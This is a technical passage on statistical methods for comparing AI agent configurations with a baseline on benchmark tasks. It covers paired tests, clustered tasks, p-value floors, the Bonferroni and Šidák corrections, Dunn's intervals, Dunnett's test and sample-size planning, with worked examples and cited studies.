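Partial credit, cost and running time need tests that use the size of each difference. All the usual tests start by subtracting the baseline's value from the configuration's on each task.

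The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a t distribution. It assumes the average difference is approximately normally distributed, which is usually reasonable with many tasks unless a few of them dominate the total.

A sign-flip permutation test replaces that assumption with a simulation. If the two agents are interchangeable, the difference on each task could just as well have had the opposite sign. A computer therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this R times. If x of the R simulated averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one, then

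p = (x + 1)/(R + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed arrangement. For pass/fail scores, going through every combination of signs gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also flips signs, but it first replaces each difference with the rank of its absolute value, with 1 for the smallest. It then compares the sum of the ranks of the positive differences with its distribution under random signs. Using ranks keeps one extreme task from dominating the result. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, a 2015 paper on comparing algorithms, notes that this test assumes the differences are symmetrically distributed. The simpler sign test, which uses only the signs of the differences, does not need that assumption but has less power.

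The symmetry assumption matters for agents because a change often lowers scores slightly on most tasks and raises them a lot on a few. Suppose a configuration loses 1 point on each of 90 tasks and gains 20 points on each of 10 others. Its average score is 1.1 points higher than the baseline's, but it is significantly worse by the Wilcoxon test, with a p-value far below 0.001. The paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.085 in the configuration's favour. A developer who plans to report an improvement in the average score should therefore use the t-test or the sign-flip test, which test the average.

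### How the tests perform with few tasks

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared these tests on simulated evaluations with 20 to 100 items, many shapes of score distribution, and real differences of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows average results at the 0.05 threshold for pass/fail scores and for continuous scores between 0 and 1. The bootstrap in the last row repeatedly resamples the observed tasks with replacement to estimate how much the average difference varies.

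| Test | Pass/fail: false positives | Pass/fail: power | Continuous: false positives | Continuous: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 1.0% | 28.4% | – | – |
| Mid-p McNemar | 1.9% | 33.2% | – | – |
| Sign-flip permutation | 1.0% | 28.4% | 4.8% | 54.1% |
| Wilcoxon | 2.7% | 35.4% | 4.8% | 53.7% |
| Paired t | 2.8% | 36.9% | 4.9% | 54.2% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.9% | 37.0% | 6.6% | 58.1% |

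For continuous scores, the t-test, the sign-flip test and Wilcoxon are practically equivalent. The bootstrap appears more powerful, but it produces too many false positives, with a rate of 13% in its worst scenario. For pass/fail scores, the exact test guarantees that the false-positive rate stays within the chosen limit, but it has about five points less power than mid-p. Arawjo recommends mid-p for pass/fail scores and Wilcoxon for graded ones. Mid-p's highest false-positive rate in any simulated condition was 7.7%, but each condition had only 300 repetitions, and random error alone raised the exact test's rate to 5.3%.

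The differences shrink as the benchmark grows. In simulations with 500 tasks, Kotawala found that exact, mid-p, approximate and bootstrap tests all had error rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. The exact test still had about three percentage points less power than mid-p.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, are more pessimistic about small evaluations. They simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often confidence intervals contained the true value. For the paired difference between two models, intervals based on a normal approximation or the bootstrap contained the true difference much too rarely when there were few questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals instead, which combine the data with a prior distribution for each model's accuracy.

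The bootstrap interval's poor coverage does less harm to p-values than to estimates of how large an improvement is. In Arawjo's simulations of paired pass/fail scores, the interval contained the true difference only 78% of the time, but when there was no difference it wrongly excluded zero in just 2.3% of cases. If two agents happen to get the same result on every task in a small sample, the interval shrinks to zero width at zero. It then misses any true difference, but it cannot cause a false positive. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

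### Repeated runs and related tasks

Running each agent several times reduces the noise from its random output but doesn't increase the number of tasks. Configuration H, with 15 wins and 9 losses, has a p-value of 0.31. If the developer ran everything five times and got the same results each time, the repeats would add no information about how H does on other tasks. But entering all 1,000 rows into the test would give H 75 wins and 45 losses, and lower its p-value to about 0.008.

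The remedy is to average each task's runs first, so that 200 tasks give 200 differences however many runs there are. Miller recommends this, and explains that pooling the answers violates the assumption of independent draws. He also shows that rerunning has a limited benefit, because K runs divide by K only the part of an average score's variance that comes from random answers, not the part that comes from the choice of questions. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Extra runs of the baseline are especially useful, because all ten comparisons use them.

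McNemar's test requires pass/fail scores, so it does not apply to averages over several runs. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of whether an index of a codebase helps a coding agent, averaged three runs per task, giving scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and used the Wilcoxon test. Liu and Ding's study of agents' memory averaged five runs per case for comparisons with a randomised baseline and used a permutation test.

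Different tasks can also be related, for example when they come from the same software project or ask about the same text. If a configuration suits one project, it will gain on many of that project's tasks together, and the benchmark holds less independent evidence than the number of tasks suggests. For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (g − 1)ρ

where g is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between two tasks in the same group. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error of one reading benchmark three times larger.

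Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Kotawala compared models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median correlation between score differences on questions in the same subject was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, this nearly doubled the variance. For the fourth- and fifth-placed models, the correlation was 0.036, which raised the number of questions needed to detect their gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

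The developer can allow for groups in a sign-flip test by flipping the signs of all the differences in a group together. This works poorly with few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the equivalent bootstrap, which resamples whole groups, on scores from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tasks come from 12 software repositories. When 40 tasks came from only two repositories, the 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score 53% of the time, because two repositories give almost no information about how much repositories differ. Qiu restored coverage to about 95% by estimating that variation from ten earlier public submissions and using it to widen the intervals.

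Whether to group tasks by repository depends on which repositories the claim covers. A company whose agent will work only on those 12 repositories can treat the tasks as separate. If the agent will work on new repositories, the company should group the tasks, because its evidence comes from only 12 sources.

### The smallest p-value a test can give

Many of these tests have a smallest possible p-value. In the exact McNemar test with d discordant pairs, the p-value reaches its minimum of 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d) when all of the pairs are wins. With five discordant pairs, that minimum is 0.0625, so the result can't reach even the uncorrected threshold of 0.05. For a sign-flip test with R random permutations, the minimum is 1/(R + 1).

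If the smallest p-value a test can produce is above the corrected threshold, the comparison cannot be significant, so the developer should check this before running anything. The table gives the minimum requirements for some families of tests.

| Tests in the family | Threshold | Discordant pairs, if all are wins | Random permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 9 | 199 |
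| 55 | 0.0009 | 12 | 1,099 |
| 240 | 0.0002 | 14 | 4,799 |

Real results are rarely so one-sided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the McNemar test with 20 cases, of which a repair method fixes eight and breaks one, giving a p-value of 0.039. Nine fixes and no breaks would have given 0.0039, so with nine discordant pairs, a single break rules out significance in a family of ten. In the constructed example, configuration F has the fewest discordant pairs, 22, and its smallest possible p-value is less than one in a million.

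The floor for random permutations is the easiest to lower, because running more permutations takes only computing time. Using many more than the minimum is wise because the estimated p-value is itself random. When the true value is 0.005, the estimate has a standard error of 0.002 with 999 permutations and 0.0002 with 100,000.

The floor is most restrictive when researchers compare averages over a few repeated runs, usually called seeds after the number that starts the random generator. With five seeds, the two-sided Wilcoxon test has a floor of 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking tool for neural networks that process graphs, reports that its smallest corrected p-value with five seeds would be about 0.375. Its demonstration uses ten seeds, which lowers the uncorrected floor to 0.002. In that demonstration, the same ten differences were significant under both the Wilcoxon test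 and the paired t-test. The t-test has no floor, but with five seeds it depends heavily on the assumption of normality, which five values are too few to check.

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) used exact Wilcoxon tests on seven seeds, for which the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁷ = 0.0156, and corrected for 24 comparisons. That correction requires the smallest p-value to be 0.0021 or lower, so none of the comparisons could have been significant. Nine seeds are enough to reach significance with ten comparisons if the difference has the same sign on every seed. But testing across seeds only shows whether the difference would reappear in new runs on the same tasks. Testing across tasks usually allows a much lower minimum p-value and also answers the developer's question about the population of tasks.

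Discordant pairs are likely to be few when the baseline already solves nearly every task or when a configuration barely changes its behaviour. The only real solution is then to use more tasks or harder ones. In their study of conversations between models, Zhang and colleagues excluded comparisons with fewer than 20 discordant pairs because they had too little power. This doesn't bias the remaining tests, because the number of discordant pairs doesn't depend on which side won them. Even with 20 pairs, the split must be at least 17 to 3 for the p-value to reach 0.005. Tarone's method, a refinement of Bonferroni, leaves a comparison out of the count if even its smallest possible p-value would not be significant.

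## Applying the Bonferroni correction

Once each configuration has a valid p-value, there are two equivalent ways to apply the Bonferroni correction. The developer can divide the threshold by the number of tests and call a difference significant if p ≤ α/m. Or the developer can leave the threshold at α and multiply each p-value instead:

adjusted p = min(1, m × p)

Multiplying each p-value by m leads to the same decisions as dividing α by m, because m × p ≤ α exactly when p ≤ α/m. The adjusted p-value is capped at 1 because a probability can't exceed 1. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) compared the ratings of human and AI judges on 15 tasks. One of its p-values was 0.068, which gives 1.02 when multiplied by 15 and is capped at 1.00. Six of the 15 p-values were below 0.05 before the correction, and two were still below it afterward.

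For the ten configurations in the constructed example, the threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005.

| Configuration | Wins–losses | Gain (points) | Exact p | Adjusted p | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24–6 | +9.0 | 0.0014 | 0.014 | Yes |
| B | 20–5 | +7.5 | 0.0041 | 0.041 | Yes |
| C | 21–6 | +7.5 | 0.0059 | 0.059 | No |
| D | 19–5 | +7.0 | 0.0066 | 0.066 | No |
| E | 18–5 | +6.5 | 0.0106 | 0.106 | No |
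| F | 17–5 | +6.0 | 0.0169 | 0.169 | No |
| G | 20–8 | +6.0 | 0.0357 | 0.357 | No |
| H | 15–9 | +3.0 | 0.31 | 1.00 | No |
| I | 12–11 | +0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| J | 10–13 | −1.5 | 0.68 | 1.00 | No |

Seven configurations were significant without the correction, but only A and B are significant with it. C has the same gain as B but narrowly misses the threshold. C may still be better than the baseline, but with ten comparisons, the evidence from 200 tasks is too weak to rule out luck.

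*GameEngineBench* has a real example of the same size, comparing Claude Fable 5 with ten other configurations. Seven of the ten p-values are far below 0.001, and the other three are 0.003, 0.013 and 0.024. The Bonferroni threshold for ten comparisons is 0.005, so eight differences are significant. If the family contains all 55 pairs, the threshold falls to 0.0009, and the difference from Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort (p = 0.003) is no longer significant. Using the family of ten would be legitimate only if someone had chosen Fable 5, the top scorer, as the baseline before seeing the results.

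### Correcting twice

The two versions of the rule are easy to combine by mistake. Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*. They tested five differences between the remarks of human project managers and those of a language model. The weakest difference had a raw p-value of 0.00415, below the threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.010, and an adjusted p-value of 0.021, below 0.05. Comparing 0.021 with 0.010 would have made a significant difference look non-significant.

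Correcting twice amounts to using a threshold of α/m². With ten tests, that is 0.0005, and neither A nor B would pass. The mistake is most likely when statistical software returns p-values it has already adjusted, so a table should state whether its p-values are adjusted and which threshold applies.

### Why the correction works

The proof relies on Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The sum can be larger because it counts an outcome twice if two of the events happen together.

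Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Only those can produce a false positive, and each has a probability of at most α/m of giving a p-value at or below α/m. Adding up these m₀ probabilities gives

FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

If seven of the ten configurations are no better or worse than the baseline, the chance of any false positive is at most 7 × 0.005 = 3.5%. The 5% limit holds whichever null hypotheses are true, and the textbook chapter *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates* proves it with this calculation. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves the limit only for the case where all the null hypotheses are true. A claim about configuration A in particular needs the broader proof.

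Neither proof assumes that the tests are independent. Researchers often believe otherwise, perhaps because the formula 1 − (1 − α)^m does require independence. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) does not use Bonferroni, partly on the grounds that it "assumes independent tests" and so is a poor fit for the study's correlated comparisons. That reason is wrong, because Bonferroni is also valid for correlated tests. With the study's 23 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold would have been 0.0022, and a result the paper highlights at p = 0.003 would have missed it. The paper's other reason, that several of its main tests were specified in advance, is more reasonable, but it affects which comparisons belong in the family, not whether Bonferroni is valid for them.

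Correlation does affect how far the true error rate falls below α, since overlapping false positives make the sum in Boole's inequality too large.

The lecture notes *High-dimensional inference* show that the correction also limits the average number of false positives. That average is at most m₀ × α/m, so ten renamed copies of the baseline produce an average of no more than 0.05 false positives per experiment, compared with 0.5 without a correction. If the ten tests always give the same result, all ten are false positives in one experiment out of 200, instead of one in 20.

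### Confidence intervals that match

Carlo Emilio Bonferroni published his inequalities in 1936. They extend Boole's inequality, and the correction uses only Boole's. Olive Jean Dunn turned the idea into a practical method for confidence intervals. *Estimation of the Medians for Dependent Variables* (Dunn, 1959) proposed joint intervals for the medians of two related variables. *Multiple Comparisons Among Means* (Dunn, 1961) gave a general method, with tables, for any number of comparisons chosen in advance. Dunn thought the method was so simple that somebody must have used it before, but she could find no record of it.

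Her method gives each of the m intervals a confidence level of 1 − α/m. With ten comparisons, each is a 99.5% interval and misses the true difference at most 0.5% of the time. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any of the ten misses is at most 5%. When there are many tasks, each interval extends 2.81 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so it is 43% wider. Configuration A's gain of 9.0 points has an ordinary 95% interval of 3.8 to 14.2 and a corrected one of 1.5 to 16.5.

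The correction widens intervals more when there are few observations. Six paired seeds give five degrees of freedom, for which Dunn's table lists a half-width of 4.78 standard errors for ten comparisons. The uncorrected half-width is 2.57, so the corrected intervals are 86% wider.

An interval and a p-value can disagree if they come from different methods. The normal approximation gives configuration C a corrected interval of 0.4 to 14.6 points, which excludes zero even though C's exact p-value is above the threshold. An exact binomial interval for the share of discordant pairs that C wins avoids this conflict. At the 99.5% confidence level, that interval is 49.5% to 94.7%, which includes the 50% expected under the null hypothesis. B's interval is 50.7% to 96.1%, which excludes 50%.

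More often, p-values and intervals disagree because only the p-values were corrected. *CTBench* (2026), a test of agents that troubleshoot telecom networks, reports corrected p-values next to ordinary 95% intervals, and warns that a result may not be significant even if its interval excludes zero. For its families of three comparisons, 98.3% intervals would match the Bonferroni correction.

Dunn also calculated how much researchers gain by listing their comparisons in advance. An earlier method by Henry Scheffé covers every possible comparison among a set of averages, including those that a researcher thinks of after seeing the data. For ten planned comparisons among ten averages, Dunn's intervals need only 47% as many observations as Scheffé's to reach the same precision. Dunn's advantage is smaller over John Tukey's method, which is designed for comparing all pairs. With eleven averages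 and plenty of data, Dunn's intervals are shorter than Tukey's for up to about 39 comparisons, so they suit ten comparisons with a baseline but not all 55 pairs. Tukey's basic method also assumes that the averages are uncorrelated, which is rarely true for agents that run on the same tasks.

### Unequal thresholds

Since only the sum of the thresholds matters, a developer can give more important configurations a larger share of α. If configuration i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, its threshold is wᵢ × α and its adjusted p-value is p/wᵢ, capped at 1. The ordinary correction gives every configuration a weight of 1/m.

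Suppose the developer had expected most from D and gave it half the total, leaving 0.025 for the other nine, or 0.0028 each. D (p = 0.0066) and A (p = 0.0014) would be significant, but B (p = 0.0041) would no longer be, because its p-value is above the new threshold. Weights help only if the developer guesses well, and the developer has to fix them in advance, like the family.

### The Šidák threshold

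If the tests are independent, Bonferroni is very slightly stricter than it has to be. Setting the exact formula 1 − (1 − t)^m equal to α and solving for the threshold t gives

t = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

For ten tests this is 0.0051 instead of 0.0050. No p-value in the constructed example falls between the two, so the results don't change. The difference stays small in larger families. Dunn calculated that with 100 independent comparisons and known variances, her intervals would all be correct at once 95.12% of the time, against a target of 95%.

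The formula is named after the Czech statistician Zbyněk Šidák, who proved a result that Dunn could not. In her account, quoted in *The conservative Bonferroni correction* (2016), Dunn thought of the Bonferroni intervals early on but assumed that anything so simple must be useless. She then spent a long time trying to prove that the slightly shorter intervals for independent estimates also work for dependent ones, before noticing that the simple intervals were nearly as short. Šidák's *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions* (1967) gave the proof for two-sided intervals around normally distributed estimates, whatever their correlations.

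Šidák's proof covers variances that are known, or unknown but equal. For unknown and unequal variances, he recommended Bonferroni. Agent comparisons usually fall into this last category, because each configuration disagrees with the baseline on a different number of tasks. With hundreds of tasks, the estimated variances are accurate enough that this matters little, but Šidák's correction also offers little improvement over Bonferroni.

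Outside these conditions, the Šidák threshold can let the chance of at least one false positive exceed 5%. For example, a configuration might be given two one-sided tests, one for an improvement and one for a decline, each at the Šidák threshold of 0.0253. If the configuration is equal to the baseline, the two tests can't both give a false positive, so the chance that either does is the sum of their probabilities, 5.06%. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.025, it is exactly 5%.

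### The cost in tasks and power

A stricter threshold requires more data. Let δ be the true difference between a configuration and the baseline, and σ the standard deviation of the difference on a single task. With N tasks, the standard error is σ/√N. A two-sided test at level α needs an estimate at least z₁₋α/₂ standard errors from zero, which is 1.96 for α = 0.05. To clear that cut-off 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, a distance written z₀.₈. Solving for N gives the formula that Kotawala uses:

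N = ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₀.₈) × σ/δ)²

The Bonferroni correction replaces α with α/m and leaves σ and δ alone. The number of tasks therefore grows by the same factor whatever the size of the difference:

((z₁₋α/₂ₘ + z₀.₈)/(z₁₋α/₂ + z₀.₈))²

The last column of the table shows what happens to the power if the developer doesn't add any tasks.

| Tests (m) | Cut-off in standard errors | Tasks needed, relative to one test | Power with no extra tasks |
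|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 5 | 2.58 | 1.49 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.70 | 50% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1.90 | 41% |
| 40 | 3.23 | 2.11 | 34% |

If a benchmark has 80% power for a single test, the true difference is 2.80 standard errors from zero. Correcting for ten tests raises the cut-off to 2.81 standard errors, so the estimate is about equally likely to fall above or below it, and power drops to about 50%.

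The first few comparisons add the most to the number of tasks needed. Going from one test to ten raises that number by 70%, while going from ten to 100 raises it by only another 40%. A developer who already has twenty configurations can therefore include a few more with only a small increase in tasks.

Suppose a configuration and the baseline get different results on 15% of tasks, as A and the baseline do. Detecting a gain of 5 points with 80% power takes about 460 tasks for a single comparison and about 790 when it is one of ten under the Bonferroni correction. With 200 tasks, the smallest gain the developer can detect with that power rises from 7.5 points to 9.7. Many useful changes to an agent produce gains of less than 7.5 points.

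These calculations give the chance of detecting one particular improvement. The chance of detecting at least one is higher when several configurations are better than the baseline. If the tests of three such configurations are independent and each has 50% power, at least one will be significant 88% of the time. Sharing a baseline usually lowers this figure, but it is still above 50%. A developer who wants only one good replacement therefore needs fewer tasks than one who wants to find every improvement.

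*Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, a study of medical trials that measure several outcomes, recommends using Bonferroni to plan the sample size even when the researchers will analyse the results with a more powerful method. The sample-size calculation for Bonferroni only requires changing the significance level. Some of the more powerful methods have thresholds that depend on the data, so planning with them may require a simulation.

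### What the correction changed on a real leaderboard

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to his 40 comparisons of small open-weight models. He called a gap resolved if the benchmark had enough questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. This is stricter than significance, because the observed gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11, and the Šidák correction multiplied it by 2.10.

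| Gap between the models (points) | Pairs | Resolved without correction | Resolved with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Over 15 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 40 | 29 | 26 |

Only three pairs went from having enough questions to having too few when the correction doubled the required number. Most of the gaps were either so large that the benchmark still had more than enough questions or so small that it had too few even for a single test. Only one of the three pairs had a gap above 5 points, and it needed 65% of the available questions before the correction and 137% after it.

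The overall figure of three in 40 probably understates how much the correction matters for agent developers. These comparisons were between different models, and more than half of the gaps exceeded 5 points, whereas variants of one agent are often closer together. For gaps of 2 to 5 points, the correction reduced the number of resolved pairs from six to four out of ten. These benchmarks also had between about 1,200 and 10,000 questions, far more than the number of tasks in most agent benchmarks.

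Kotawala also examined the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. Four pairs were unresolved without a correction, and correcting for nine comparisons left that number unchanged. Correcting for all 45 possible pairs multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.14. Kotawala reports only that the original four pairs remain unresolved, but his figures imply a fifth, because the models in fifth and sixth place would need about 12,400 questions and the benchmark has 12,032. Although the benchmark is slightly too small to detect a gap of that size reliably, the difference between these two models is still significant after the same correction, with a p-value of 0.00006 against a threshold of 0.0011.

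## Why Bonferroni is conservative, and by how much

With ten comparisons at a threshold of 0.005 each, the Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. The true rate is nearly always lower, for four reasons. Boole's inequality counts outcomes with several false positives more than once, even when the tests are independent. Comparisons with a shared baseline are correlated. Some configurations really differ from the baseline, so they can't produce false positives. And tests on pass/fail scores can produce only a limited set of p-values.

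Ten comparisons need 70% more tasks than one, but only part of that increase comes from this gap. A method with a true error rate of exactly 5% across all ten comparisons would also need a stricter threshold than 0.05, and so more tasks. Bonferroni is wasteful only to the extent that its threshold is stricter than that method's.

### Double counting in independent tests

If the ten tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of no false positive is 0.995¹⁰ = 0.9511, so the family-wise error rate is 4.89%. The 0.11-point gap from 5% comes almost entirely from outcomes in which two tests give false positives. There are 45 pairs of tests, and the probability that both tests in a given pair give false positives is 0.005² = 0.000025, which adds up to 0.0011 across all pairs.

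The gap hardly grows with more tests, as Dunn's calculation for 100 comparisons showed. The online notes *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* explain that very rare independent events are almost mutually exclusive, because two of them seldom happen at once. The correction can therefore be much looser only if the tests are positively associated.

The critical values in Tamhane's *Statistical Analysis of Designed Experiments* (2009) show that Bonferroni is only slightly conservative when the comparisons are independent. For ten independent two-sided comparisons with plenty of data, an estimate must be at least 2.800 standard errors from zero to keep the familywise error rate at exactly 5%. Bonferroni requires 2.807. To reach 80% power, it therefore needs 0.4% more tasks, or two more in a benchmark of 500.

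### How a shared baseline correlates the tests

Let B be the baseline's score on a randomly chosen task, and X and Y the scores of two configurations. Suppose all three have the same variance σ². For pass/fail scores this is automatically true under the null hypotheses, because equal success rates give equal variances. Let r_cb be the correlation between each configuration and the baseline, and r_cc the correlation between the two configurations. The covariance of the two differences is

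Cov(X − B, Y − B) = Cov(X, Y) − Cov(X, B) − Cov(Y, B) + Var(B) = σ²(1 + r_cc − 2r_cb)

Each difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r_cb). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation between the differences:

ρ = (1 + r_cc − 2r_cb) / (2(1 − r_cb))

The average differences over many independent tasks have the same correlation. If the configurations resemble each other as much as they resemble the baseline, then r_cc = r_cb and the formula gives 1/2 for any common value. This applies to renamed copies, since two runs of a copy are no more alike than a run of a copy and a run of the baseline.

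Other designs give very different values, as these illustrative cases show.

| Design | r_cb | r_cc | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copies of the baseline | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Several prompts for a new model, with the baseline on an old model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Small changes to the baseline, each affecting different tasks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the second design, the new configurations share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so if one happens to beat the baseline on this sample of tasks, the others probably will too. In the third, each configuration differs from the baseline on its own set of tasks, and luck on one set doesn't affect results on the others. A correlation of exactly zero is unlikely in practice because luck in the baseline's run still affects every comparison. Randomness in the agents' output limits how high r_cc can go, because even two runs of the same agent disagree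 on some tasks.

The next table shows how these correlations affect ten two-sided comparisons when every null hypothesis is true and there are many tasks. Bonferroni's cut-off is 2.81 standard errors in every row. The last column compares this cut-off, at 80% power, with the one that would give an error rate of exactly 5%.

| Correlation between differences | True error rate with Bonferroni | Cut-off for exactly 5% | Tasks saved by using it |
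|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 2.80 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 2.72 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1.6% | 2.38 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.96 | 41% |

Arawjo cautions against familiar corrections such as Bonferroni when comparisons share items, because that makes them strongly dependent. But Bonferroni is only slightly too strict at a correlation of 0.5, so sharing tasks and a baseline is not enough to cause a large loss of power. The loss becomes substantial when the configurations are much more like each other than like the baseline.

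### Dunnett's test

The cut-off of 2.72 comes from a test that Charles Dunnett published in 1955 for comparing several treatments with one control group. The test divides each difference by its standard error to get an ordinary t statistic, then compares every statistic with the distribution of the largest one when all the null hypotheses are true. In that case, at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest statistic passes the cut-off, so a cut-off that the largest passes 5% of the time gives a family-wise error rate of 5%.

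University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* uses a simulation to show how the cut-off for significance rises with the number of comparisons. The simulation draws 10,000 sets of t statistics with a correlation of 0.5, keeps the largest from each set, and finds the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. For one-sided tests with 30 observations per group, the cut-off is 1.68 for one comparison, 2.28 for five and 2.49 for ten. The guide was written for chemistry students who were puzzled that a significant result stopped being significant when they added one more compound to the analysis. The same can happen with Bonferroni, or any other method whose cut-off depends on the number of comparisons.

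For ten two-sided comparisons, Tamhane lists Dunnett's cut-off as 2.716, which is equivalent to testing each p-value at 0.0066 instead of Bonferroni's 0.005. If a benchmark gives a single comparison 80% power, each of ten comparisons has 50% power with Bonferroni and 53% with Dunnett. Restoring 80% power takes 70% more tasks with Bonferroni and 61% more with Dunnett. Most of the loss of power that critics attribute to Bonferroni therefore comes from limiting the family-wise error rate with a single cut-off for all ten comparisons.

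Bonferroni overcorrects weak results more than strong ones. In the University of Virginia Library simulation with ten comparisons, a t statistic of 2.1 has an adjusted p-value of 0.12, while Bonferroni would give about 0.18. Weak results are common enough that several often occur together, so Boole's inequality double-counts more of them. The gap makes little practical difference because neither value is close to significance.

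Dunnett's advantage is greater when data are scarce. With ten degrees of freedom, its cut-off is 3.29 and Bonferroni's is 3.58, so Dunnett's intervals are 8% shorter, compared with 3% when there are many observations. Part of the increase arises because the standard version of Dunnett's test uses one estimate of the noise for every comparison. With few data, that estimate is uncertain, and its errors affect all the t statistics together.

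The standard Dunnett test treats the groups as independent, which is a serious drawback for agent evaluation because all the agents ran on the same tasks. It was designed for experiments in which each treatment has its own patients or samples. In the constructed example, configuration A has a p-value of 0.07 without pairing, so its difference from the baseline would no longer be significant. A developer who replaces a paired test and Bonferroni with the standard Dunnett test can lose far more power than the 5% saving in tasks can make up for. A suitable version would use the paired differences and estimate their correlations from the data, which resampling methods do automatically.

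Extra runs of the baseline can help more than a change of correction. The University of Virginia Library guide cites research by Neuhäuser and colleagues showing that, with k treatments, the control group should have about √k times as many observations as each treatment group. For ten configurations, that suggests running the baseline three times. If the configurations are renamed copies of the baseline, all of the noise in the difference comes from randomness between runs. Averaging three baseline runs lowers the variance of the difference from 2v to 4v/3, where v is the variance of one run on a task. This reduces the number of tasks needed by a third, but requires 13 runs of the benchmark instead of 11. The saving would be smaller for real configurations, because extra runs don't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks.

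### Similarity between models and the reuse of test sets

Image-recognition researchers faced the same question before language-model agents existed. When they collected new images for ImageNet, the best-known dataset in the field, the newer and better models kept their lead. According to the standard theory, some of the apparent progress should have been luck, because thousands of teams had tested their models on the same few datasets for years.

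Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the models' similarity was part of the explanation. Across all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models, the two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the images, compared with 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. When models make the same mistakes, chance tends to raise or lower their scores together, so testing another similar model adds less risk of a misleading score than testing an unrelated one.

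The researchers then calculated how many models could be tested on 50,000 images before the risk that at least one score was off by more than a percentage point reached 5%. Boole's inequality guarantees that 257,397 models can be tested within that limit, and allowing for the models' observed similarity raised the number about fourfold. Only about 10% more images would be needed to get the same increase without using the similarity, because the required cut-off grows very slowly with the number of models.

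A high rate of agreement doesn't necessarily mean a high correlation. For two pass/fail scores with the same success rate p, the correlation is 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)), where d is the share of discordant pairs. The ImageNet models were 75.6% accurate on average, so 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. Mania and colleagues also examined 20 models from an automatic search on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. These models agreed on 97.5% of the images, but they were 96.8% accurate, so most of the agreement came from both models being right. Their correlation was about 0.60, almost the same as for ImageNet.

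The study covered errors in each model's own score, but a developer tests differences from a baseline. If all the models, including the baseline, had a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the differences would still have a correlation of ρ = 1/2, and the saving would still be about 5%.

### Configurations that really differ from the baseline

The proof of the correction showed that the family-wise error rate is at most m₀α/m, where m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses. A developer who somehow knew m₀ could use the threshold α/m₀ and still have an error rate of at most 5%. The table shows how much difference this would make with ten comparisons.

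| True null hypotheses | Limit on the error rate with Bonferroni | Threshold if the developer knew m₀ | Tasks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.0050 | 0% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 0.0071 | 6% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.0100 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.0167 | 21% |

If half of the configurations really differ from the baseline, Bonferroni therefore loses more to this cause than to a correlation of 0.5. The developer doesn't know m₀, but can sometimes recover part of the loss with Holm's method. Once the developer has rejected some null hypotheses, fewer remain that could produce a false positive, so Holm's method relaxes the threshold for the rest.

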